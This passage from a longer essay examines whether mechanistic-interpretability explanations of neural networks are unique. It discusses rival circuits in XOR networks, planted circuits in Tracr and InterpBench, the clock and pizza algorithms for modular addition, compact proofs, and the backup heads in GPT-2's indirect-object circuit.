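
The network has six connections, so there are 64 possible subsets. Only the full set computes XOR, so the circuit search returns a single circuit.

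In the interpretation search, neuron h₂ is clearly an AND gate, but neuron h₁ takes three values, so the cut-off between 0 and 1 can go in two places. A low cut-off makes h₁ an OR gate, and a high one makes it another AND gate. The high cut-off fails the consistency test because both neurons would then translate to 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the network's outputs differ.

That leaves h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, but the output gate is still ambiguous. It could be "h₁ and not h₂" or XOR again. These gates differ only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which no input produces, since AND can't be true when OR is false. Both therefore pass a consistency check on the four inputs. An intervention can separate them by giving h₁ its value from the input (0, 0) and h₂ its value from (1, 1). The output is then −2, which counts as 0, so the gate is "h₁ and not h₂" rather than XOR.

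### The counts

Neither search produced a unique explanation for XOR. In one network that Méloux and colleagues trained on the task, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search found two algorithms that fitted the network perfectly, and a total of 159 minimal mappings that place them in the network.

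This network was not unusual. As layer width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one minimal mapping, and none had only one interpreted circuit.

Some growth in the number of explanations is inevitable as networks widen, because wider networks have more subgraphs. With two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, a network has 10 connections at width two and 40 at width five, so the number of subsets of connections grows about a billionfold. The number of explanations grew far more slowly. Most subgraphs of a wide network must therefore fail the test, but uniqueness depends on how many pass, and that number rose with width.

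Training some of the networks to compute up to four functions at once had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues found that the counts fell as the number of functions rose, though the ambiguity remained. It also persisted with longer training and added noise. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in one sub-network of a network trained on the MNIST digits.

### How many of these circuits are really rivals?

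The count of 85 includes every circuit that reproduces the behaviour, not just the minimal ones. If a small circuit and a larger circuit containing it both reproduce the behaviour, both are counted. We can show how much difference this can make by adding a spare neuron, h₃, which computes the same thing as h₁, to the textbook network and comparing two ways of weighting the three neurons in the output.

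| Output | Perfect circuits | Minimal circuits | Circuits with the fewest connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₃ − 2h₂ | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₃ − 2.4h₂ | 9 | 4 | 2 |

With the weights in the top row, h₁ and h₂ are enough to get every answer right, and adding h₃ doesn't change that. A search can leave h₃ out, include it with both of its inputs, or include it with either one alone, which makes four perfect circuits. All four contain the same minimal circuit. The two circuits that give h₃ only one input don't contain each other, so finding perfect circuits that aren't nested doesn't prove that there are rivals.

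The bottom row has four minimal circuits that are real rivals. One uses h₁ with h₂, another uses h₃ with h₂, and the other two feed x₁ into either h₁ or h₃ and x₂ into the other.

Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the sparsest circuit would not restore uniqueness, and the example supports them. The preference cuts nine circuits to two, h₁ and h₃, but size cannot decide between them. The same thing happens in trained networks. A forum series called "Which Circuit is it?", whose fourth part is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, repeated the exhaustive search on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. It found perfect circuits on different sets of neurons, and also pairs with the same number of connections but different wiring. Sparsity would still be a useful filter because it would remove the padded versions of each circuit and make the reported number of circuits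 much smaller.

The small number of inputs also inflates the count. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit counts as perfect if its output falls on the right side of a cut-off for all four. In the bottom row of the table, the full network outputs 1.2 where the answer is 1, while its smallest circuits output 0.6. If a circuit had to match the full network's output to within 0.1, only one of the nine perfect circuits would remain, and it would be the entire network, leaving no simpler circuit.

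Running a circuit as a standalone network means setting everything outside it to zero, and this creates some of the rivals. The two mixed circuits in the example work only because h₁ and h₃ take values that they don't have in the intact network. On the input (0, 1), for instance, h₁ is normally 1, but it is 0 in the circuit that feeds it x₁ alone. The six-component XOR network described earlier had five minimal circuits when the outside components were zero and only one when they could vary independently. Many of the 85 might well disappear under a standard like that. Zeroing can also wrongly reject a circuit that needs a constant signal from outside.

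Still, neither problem can explain the whole result. The 159 mappings come from swapping values inside the network, so they don't depend on running circuits by themselves, and the digit network receives far more than four distinct inputs. I would therefore trust the finding that these networks have several explanations under common criteria, and put little weight on the exact numbers.

### Spare capacity

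*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examines when equivalent circuits arise. It also uses small perceptrons on Boolean tasks, but varies the architecture and the training. Wider hidden layers again gave significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity helped only a little. One of them, L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero by penalising their size, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

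The complexity of the task was a strong predictor. When the task became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but their circuits became increasingly redundant. Many circuits can contain the same route from input to output, as with the padded circuits in the example above, where four perfect circuits shared a single core.

These results fit those of Méloux and colleagues if the number of circuits depends on spare capacity. The textbook XOR network has no spare neurons and exactly one circuit. Widening the layers or simplifying the task leaves more neurons spare, while adding tasks leaves fewer. If this explanation is right, a unique circuit is least likely in a large network performing an easy task. This is only a conjecture for language models, which have enormous numbers of components but also perform an enormous number of tasks.

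Exhaustive searches can also use interventions from the start. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity, that is, to report whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s so far. For every set of hidden units, they replaced the units' activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the network carried on as if it had read that sequence instead. All 30 networks had perfect accuracy, but the smallest set that reached the threshold of 0.9, roughly nine passes in ten, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

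He and colleagues ran a similar test on the store-sentence task, using GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. They tried all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in each model. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads, but exactly one pair was enough in each of the other five.

Of all these counts, this one comes closest to finding a unique circuit, and its models are vastly larger than the XOR networks. But the pair that passed is unique only among pairs. A group of three or more heads that doesn't include that pair might also pass, and it would then contain a rival minimal circuit. The test also identifies only the heads that carry the answer, not the components that compute it.

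Two other studies suggest that the ambiguity isn't limited to tiny networks. Yavuz tested every subset of small neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families, and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and take this as a sign that the result of Méloux and colleagues persists at that scale.

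### Trying to break the tie in one network

The forum series is useful because it applies different tests to the same network. Its XOR network had several perfect circuits, and the posts focus on two of the leading ones, numbered 34 and 44. Each number identifies a set of neurons, with as many of the connections between them as possible.

| Test | Did it separate 34 from 44? |
|---|---|
| Answers on the four ordinary inputs | No, both were perfect |
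| Inputs with a little noise | Not clearly, since each did better on one comparison |
| Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) | No |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit to ordinary values | Slightly, in favour of 34 |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit to extreme values | No, most circuits passed |
| Changing neurons outside the circuit to ordinary values | No, both passed |
| Changing neurons outside the circuit to extreme values | No, every circuit failed |
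| Transplanting the circuit's activations between two inputs | No, several circuits were perfect |
| Transplanting everything else's activations between two inputs | Yes, 34 alone scored highest |

The tests in the top three rows, which compare only outputs, separated circuits better when the network had been trained without noise, but they then gave conflicting results. In that network, circuit 44 did better on noisy inputs and circuit 47 did better on unusual ones. According to the posts, this happens because training without noise doesn't constrain the network's behavior beyond the four ordinary inputs, so its circuits can behave quite differently on other inputs while agreeing on those four.

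The researcher edits the network inside or outside the circuit, then compares the full network's response with what the circuit predicts. Extreme edits inside the circuit were probably uninformative because the neurons' activation function, tanh, flattens out at large values. Almost any circuit will agree with the network once both are in the flat region. Extreme edits outside the circuit were uninformative because no circuit could withstand them.

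The transplants, a form of activation patching, singled out circuit 34. Transplanting a circuit's own activations tests whether the circuit is enough to restore or spoil the answer, and many circuits passed. Transplanting the activations of everything else tests whether the rest of the network can restore or spoil the answer by itself, and circuit 34 clearly did best on this second test.

However, the whole network would get a perfect score on that last test, because there is nothing outside it to transplant. Larger circuits therefore tend to score better, and the test needs some limit on size before it can identify a useful one. It also wouldn't single out one of several true duplicates, since each would fail it, just as each fails Wang and colleagues' completeness standard.

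After settling on the neurons of circuit 34, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* compared the ways of wiring them together. Every variant got the same score, which is to be expected because the test changes the activations of neurons and the variants all have the same neurons. The post suggests studying the weights directly as the next step. So even in a network with four hidden neurons, the best result was a unique set of neurons with several possible wirings, and that result came from one trained network.

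### Does an explanation need to be the only one?

Méloux and colleagues suggest tightening the criteria, perhaps by requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. But they also ask whether it is worth requiring an explanation to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control what a network does, two explanations that work equally well may both be acceptable, but they think several incompatible explanations are a problem if the goal is to understand the network.

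Rival circuits can matter even to a pragmatist, who cares only whether an explanation helps predict or control the network. For example, the XOR network in which h₁ and h₃ are interchangeable still computes XOR after an engineer deletes h₁. In the network trained without noise, circuits that agree on every tested input can disagree on the next one. A pragmatist can reply that these explanations failed at prediction or control, and that we should test for those directly. That seems right, but those tests would have to include a search for rival circuits.

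In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a trained network contains a real explanation of its behaviour, in the form of its internal computations, and that researchers should try to extract it rather than settle for useful predictions. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

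In the example with four minimal circuits, this stronger standard rules out the two mixed ones, because they give h₁ and h₃ different values from those in the network. It doesn't distinguish between the remaining two, since h₁ and h₃ have the activations that each circuit assigns them. If the aim is to match as many activations as possible, the best candidate is the whole network, which doesn't count as an explanation.

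Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be compressed, which means leaving out some detail, and they accept that how much to leave out depends on the user's purpose. Someone who needs a safety guarantee may want far more precision than someone who only wants to steer the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the underlying explanation, the one researchers are trying to approximate, is unique. To support this, they adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. In its usual form, that argument gives a reason to believe a successful theory, but it is much less help when two theories are equally successful, as they are here. Even if the network has a single real computation, it may not have a single best summary.

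Another response is to change what counts as a different explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues for comparing the families of circuits that could implement each interpretation, rather than single circuits, because one interpretation can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many interpretations. It proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if their families are approximately the same. This would stop researchers from counting trivial variants as rivals, but they would still have to choose between interpretations when a circuit fits two whose families differ.

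Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid theories coexist in some sciences, and that interpretability may have to accept this too. Classical mechanics is a familiar example. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian approach takes the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx², and finds the path that makes the total of this quantity over time stationary. The Hamiltonian approach takes the sum of the two energies, written in terms of position x and momentum p as p²/2m + ½kx², and derives one equation for how x changes and another for how p changes. Both give the same motion, ma = −kx, where a is the acceleration. Physicists use whichever approach is more convenient and don't worry about which is correct.

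The comparison with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian accounts of the spring works for some of the ambiguity in neural networks, such as two equivalent logical formulas that describe the same neurons. It works badly for rival circuits. The two accounts of the spring translate into each other, so no experiment on the spring could favour one of them. Circuits made of different neurons lead to different predictions about what will happen when a particular neuron is deleted, and a researcher can test these by deleting it. If the behaviour survives the loss of h₁ and also survives the loss of h₃, the researcher has found two working circuits in the network rather than two competing theories of it, and an account that mentions only one circuit is incomplete.

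## Networks whose mechanism is built in or fully worked out

The exhaustive searches listed every circuit that fitted, but nobody knew beforehand which one to expect. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by building a mechanism into a network and checking whether it is the only one there. They can also choose a task so simple that several teams can work out the whole mechanism and compare their accounts.

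### Compiling a program into weights

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects some positions and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

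The running example in the Tracr paper is a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. To compile it, Tracr builds a graph of these operations and works out every value each can produce. It translates each operation into an attention or MLP block and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that nothing else may use. Tracr then joins the blocks and writes out the weight matrices.

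The resulting network alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers. The program uses only the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, and the other two layers are idle. Zeroing the first MLP layer makes every mark 0, and zeroing the second attention layer removes the answer, so both are necessary. Together they give the right answer on every input, and adding an idle layer doesn't change that. By the test for a determined circuit, they are the only minimal circuit made of whole layers.

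This uniqueness comes from the program. If a program computed the fraction twice, in separate steps, and returned the larger result, the compiled network could have two minimal circuits, since either copy would be enough. Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two variables share a direction, so a search that succeeds on them may fail on a trained network.

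### Training a network to carry a planted circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test cases by training networks to imitate compiled ones. Of the 86 small transformers in the collection, 85 carry circuits from Tracr programs, and one carries a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the store sentences.

They first assigned each part of the compiled circuit to a component of the new network, choosing attention heads at random within the right layer. During training, they ran both networks on one input while giving a part of the circuit and its assigned component the values they take on another input. If the outputs differed, they adjusted the new network to reduce the difference.

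Gupta and colleagues found that this existing method lets unassigned components affect the answer, so they added a penalty for any change in the output when an unassigned component receives its value from another input. They trained the 16 main models until swaps of assigned and unassigned components gave the right result every time on the validation data.

They then scored five automated discovery methods against the planted circuits. Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps. The score, the area under the ROC curve, compares the share of planted edges the method keeps with the share of other edges it keeps, across all settings. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, did best, though one gradient-based method was statistically indistinguishable from it. This score counts any other circuit as a mistake, even an equally faithful one, so it matters whether planting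 one circuit excludes all others.

It doesn't guarantee that. The table shows what happened in five of the tasks when Gupta and colleagues replaced unassigned components with their averages.

| Task | Outputs changed by replacing one unassigned component, at most | Accuracy after replacing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Classify tokens by their emojis | 0% | 100% |
| Reverse each word, with exceptions | 0% | 83.7% |
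| Abbreviate each token | 0% | 74.1% |
| Repeat each token incrementally | 0% | 64.1% |
| Give the fraction of x's so far | 9% | 0% |

In the token-repeating task, no unassigned component mattered on its own, but replacing them all made more than a third of the outputs wrong. The planted circuit alone is therefore not faithful at a 10% tolerance. If the standard were monotonic, this would prove that the network has several minimal circuits, because the unassigned components would form a blocking set in which each member is dispensable.

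Some of the damage may have another cause, since Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. The score also depends on the tolerance. The 0% in the last row is the share of outputs within 0.05 of the original. The same circuit gets 84.1% right with a margin of 0.25 and 98.9% with a margin of 0.5.

The training penalty probably explains part of the result. It swaps one unassigned component at a time, so it can miss a pair of components that back each other up. Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, for which they swapped random groups of unassigned components together to discourage such backups.

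Planting a circuit rules out some rivals. In 11 of the 16 tasks, swapping any single planted component changed essentially every output. Under a monotonic standard, a rival in one of these networks must contain all the planted components and can differ only in what it adds. (In GPT-2 small, by contrast, some components outside Wang and colleagues' circuit had a larger effect than some inside it.) But in a task that copies the input, at least one planted component had no measurable effect, so that circuit includes a part it doesn't need. The training also doesn't control whether a head affects the output through where it attends or through what it copies, so one planted head may be consistent with several more detailed circuits.

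### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, hoping the circuits would be small enough to read. They did not build in a mechanism. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

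They looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. The candidate components were single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each component had an on-off switch, and an optimiser adjusted all the switches together to keep both the circuit size and the task loss low. A component that was switched off took its average value over the training data. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. At any given loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

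The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string.

To check sufficiency, Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with averages, and the task loss stayed low. To check necessity, they replaced only the circuit with averages, which badly damaged performance. The necessity check rules out a backup circuit that shares no component with the one they found, since that backup would have kept working, but it can't rule out a rival that shares some components. In the earlier example, where a behaviour needs a and either b or c, removing a and b together stops the behaviour even though {a, c} is a rival to {a, b}.

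One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention layer averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and writes the result to a channel of the residual stream. The next attention layer writes almost the same signal to the same channel, partly by recomputing it and partly by copying it. Gao and colleagues checked that the later signal was close to a linear function of the earlier one, because rescaling can otherwise hide structure. They then removed the later contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. The simplified circuit is easier to read, but it leaves out redundancy that the network has.

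Sparsity may well reduce the number of rivals, because a network with few weights has little room for duplicates and a neuron with few connections offers few alternative routes. But the bracket circuit still had a duplicate, and training for sparsity only slightly reduced the number of equivalent circuits in the small perceptrons discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues' procedure includes 256 pruning runs for each model and task, with varying settings. Comparing the circuits from all the runs that reach the target loss would be an easy way to look for rivals.

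Their circuits also do not meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard under which every component outside the circuit may take any value it has on the training data. Early results suggested that this standard was much harder to meet than one that replaces those components with averages. The average-based standard isn't guaranteed to be monotonic, so the quick test for a determined circuit isn't reliable here.

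The evidence about the algorithm is better. Since the bracket circuit averages a signal rather than counting brackets, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full network did make these mistakes on long nested lists, and an exact counter would not have. This rules out exact counting but doesn't show whether the circuit's location is unique. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have individually understandable roles, which is not true of dense models.

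### Adding on a circle: the clock and the pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, where p is 12, 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and found two different algorithms.

Both place the numbers around a circle, with a at the point Eₐ = (cos wa, sin wa). Here w is 2πk/p for some whole number k, and an ordinary clock has k = 1. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work, adds the two angles using the identities

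cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The network gives each candidate answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is largest for the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding the angles:

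(Eₐ + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This midpoint lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite that if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right answer either way, because a difference of 180° becomes a full turn. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling gives 30°. A network can approximately double an angle by taking absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

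The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another.

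The clock and pizza algorithms can both reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. The pizza should score 1 because averaging treats both inputs alike, whereas the clock multiplies them and generally scores lower. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct logits among inputs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all inputs. It is low when a − b largely determines the logit, as the pizza's extra factor implies.

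| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Below 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | Typically 0.4 to 1 | Typically 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

These results rule out the clock as an account of the network with constant attention. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of that network's main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

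The evidence for the pizza is less specific than the evidence against the clock. Zhong and colleagues prove that if a sum of multiples of the sines and cosines of the two angles treats a and b alike, it contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Many circuits that begin by averaging could therefore produce the same pattern, so Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its output pattern rather than by one set of steps. The trained networks used a more complicated approximation for the doubling than the one above.

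Other algorithms besides the clock and the pizza are also candidates. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the remaining networks for future study, so their measurements can be used to choose between the clock and the pizza only in networks where one of the two is already plausible.

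Shifting the attention used in training from constant toward ordinary also switched networks from the pizza to the clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Networks near that point may run the pizza on some circles and the clock on others. Even when every circle runs the pizza, the circles aren't duplicates like those in the earlier examples. The constant-attention network had only 32.8% accuracy when a single circle was kept, so it needs several circles to correct one another's errors.

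### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of evenly spaced values, called a coset, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

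The number 59 is prime, so a network can't use its factors to narrow down the answer, but neurons can do something similar. One of the frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network is 17. A neuron whose activation follows a cosine of that frequency peaks at 0. Its activation is almost as high at 7 and −7, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59, and a little lower at 14 and −14. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. One such neuron narrows the answer to roughly one set, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further until one answer stands out.

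McCracken and colleagues also work out how many frequencies this needs. With m frequencies, the right answer gets m cosines that all equal 1, while the cosines for a wrong answer partly cancel. For a modulus n, a random set of frequencies is very likely to separate the right answer from all the others once m is a modest multiple of log n. They trained clocks, pizzas and perceptrons with many different moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew like log n. The exception is a perceptron with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses about n/2.

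Zhong and colleagues' measurements still stand, and the clock and the pizza still respond differently to numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The abstract algorithm leaves open whether a network adds angles or averages points. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. By Méloux and colleagues' definition, the abstract account and the more detailed one don't conflict, since they simplify the network to different degrees. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it runs the clock or the pizza, but the shared algorithm may be more useful for comparing networks of different designs. A very abstract account can fit almost anything, but this one included a testable claim about the number of frequencies, and the claim held up.

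### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where every element has an inverse. The permutations of a list also form a group, in which combining two means carrying out one after the other. Researchers have trained small networks to combine permutations too, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

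Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an explanation based on representations. A representation ρ assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, which means ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them and gives each candidate c the logit tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock's logit.

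Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded that they use cosets instead. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the network applies permutation b and then permutation a, and must compute whether the item in place 1 ends up in place 2. Let u be the place to which b moves that item, and v the place from which a moves an item to place 2. The item ends up in place 2 exactly when u = v, so a neuron that receives u − v can detect this. The permutations that move an item from place 1 to place 2 form a coset, and a few such facts can identify a single permutation.

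The weights alone may not show whether the network multiplies matrices or checks cosets and combines the results. One representation gives each permutation a matrix of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row 2, column 1 if the permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 2. The permutations that make this move form a coset, so that entry records whether a permutation belongs to it. Weights that track cosets therefore also track a representation, and finding a representation in the weights supports both accounts of what the network does next.

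McCracken and colleagues, whose own theory builds on cosets, say that Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that networks learn the representation algorithm for every group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found instead, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, that the representation and coset accounts both left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. They proposed a fuller account to unify the two and tested it by turning it into a proof about the networks' accuracy.

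### Turning an explanation into a proof

The most direct way to prove a small network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact answer without any understanding of the network, but the computation required grows quickly. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four whole numbers from 1 to 64. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as the tightest possible guarantee with the least possible computation.

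Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could check how much more attention the larger number in every pair gets, and how strongly copying each number favours the right output. With 64 numbers, this takes a few thousand checks. For everything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the most harmful value the weights allow. If the right answer still scores highest for every list in a group, the proof counts those lists as correct. It counts all other lists as failures. The share counted as correct is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

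A bound far below the real accuracy shows that something is missing from the explanation, but it doesn't show what. The explanation might be wrong, or right about only part of the mechanism. It might also capture every pattern but leave out many small irregularities. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 5, and ten leftover terms can each change the lead by up to 1. These terms may nearly cancel in practice, but the proof has to allow for a loss of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and see them as a key obstacle, but they still found that the tightness of a bound could serve as a measure of how faithful an explanation is.

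This kind of proof is a good test of whether an explanation omits a duplicate circuit, because it concerns the intact network. Suppose two duplicate circuits each put the right answer ahead by 5. A proof that explains only one of them has to treat the other's output as unexplained and allow for its worst case. If that worst case puts the right answer behind by 5, the guaranteed lead falls to zero, and restoring it requires an explanation that covers both circuits. A proof that takes little compute and gives a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation has no large gap. It doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since two different descriptions of the same weights might both lead to good proofs.

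Wu and colleagues obtained bounds that strongly supported their account for a large fraction of the networks they studied. When they examined the networks for which they had failed to obtain bounds, they found that many didn't fit the account. In those cases the failed proof was a reason to suspect the account, but they had to look inside the network to reject it. Zhong and colleagues could reject the clock account of the constant-attention network because it made a definite prediction about the logits that turned out to be false. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found the representation and coset accounts of the group networks incomplete, and kept parts of both.

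## Ablation and patching experiments on language models

Nobody knows a pretrained language model's mechanism in advance, and the model has too many subsets of components to test them all. Researchers mostly study its circuits by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. The best-known result of this kind is still the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

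### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for every component that reads it, whereas path patching replaces it for only one of those components and holds the other heads at their original values. This isolates the head's direct influence on that component. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated.

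"Interpretability in the Wild" studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, "Mary". It first looked for attention heads that act directly on the output, and found three that favour the right name and two that work against it. It then looked for the heads that steer the attention of those three, and repeated the search back towards the start of the network. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

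| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the store sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
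| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly help only when the name movers are missing |

Further experiments support the labels. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the head's top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also gave the S-inhibition heads a signal pointing to the wrong position, which changed the average score from 3.55 in favour of "Mary" to 0.99 in favour of "John".

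### Three tests of the circuit

The 26-head circuit is 87% faithful, scoring 0.46 below the whole network's 3.56. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 of the same heads, with no backup or negative heads, whose score was only 0.1 from the network's. The missing negative heads probably explain some of this difference. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative heads from the 26-head circuit, its score rose to 4.07, above the whole network's. Adding components can therefore move a circuit's score further from the network's.

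The 26-head circuit contains a smaller one that is at least as faithful, so it isn't minimal in the sense used so far. Wang and colleagues used a weaker test of minimality, designed to exclude irrelevant heads but keep redundant ones. For each head v, they looked for a set K of other heads such that, after K is removed from the circuit, removing v as well changes the score. Every head passed, but the smallest change was only about 1% of the network's score. In a network with two duplicate circuits, every part of both would pass, because K can be the other duplicate.

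The hardest test was completeness, which compares the circuit with the network after the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups produced small gaps between the two. Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads with large effects, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. The 13-head circuit did worse on the easier versions of the test but about equally badly on the sets built this way. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and they couldn't say what those heads had in common. If the network keeps its score after the removals while the circuit loses its own, then components outside the circuit can do some of what the circuit does.

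### Heads that take over

Removing all three name movers had lowered the score by only 5%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged network and found other heads acting on the output. They kept eight of these, using a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. In the intact network, four of the eight had behaved like weaker name movers, two had attended equally to both names, one had favoured "John", and one had made the name it attended to less likely. After the removal, one of the negative heads also switched from making the correct name less likely to making it more likely.

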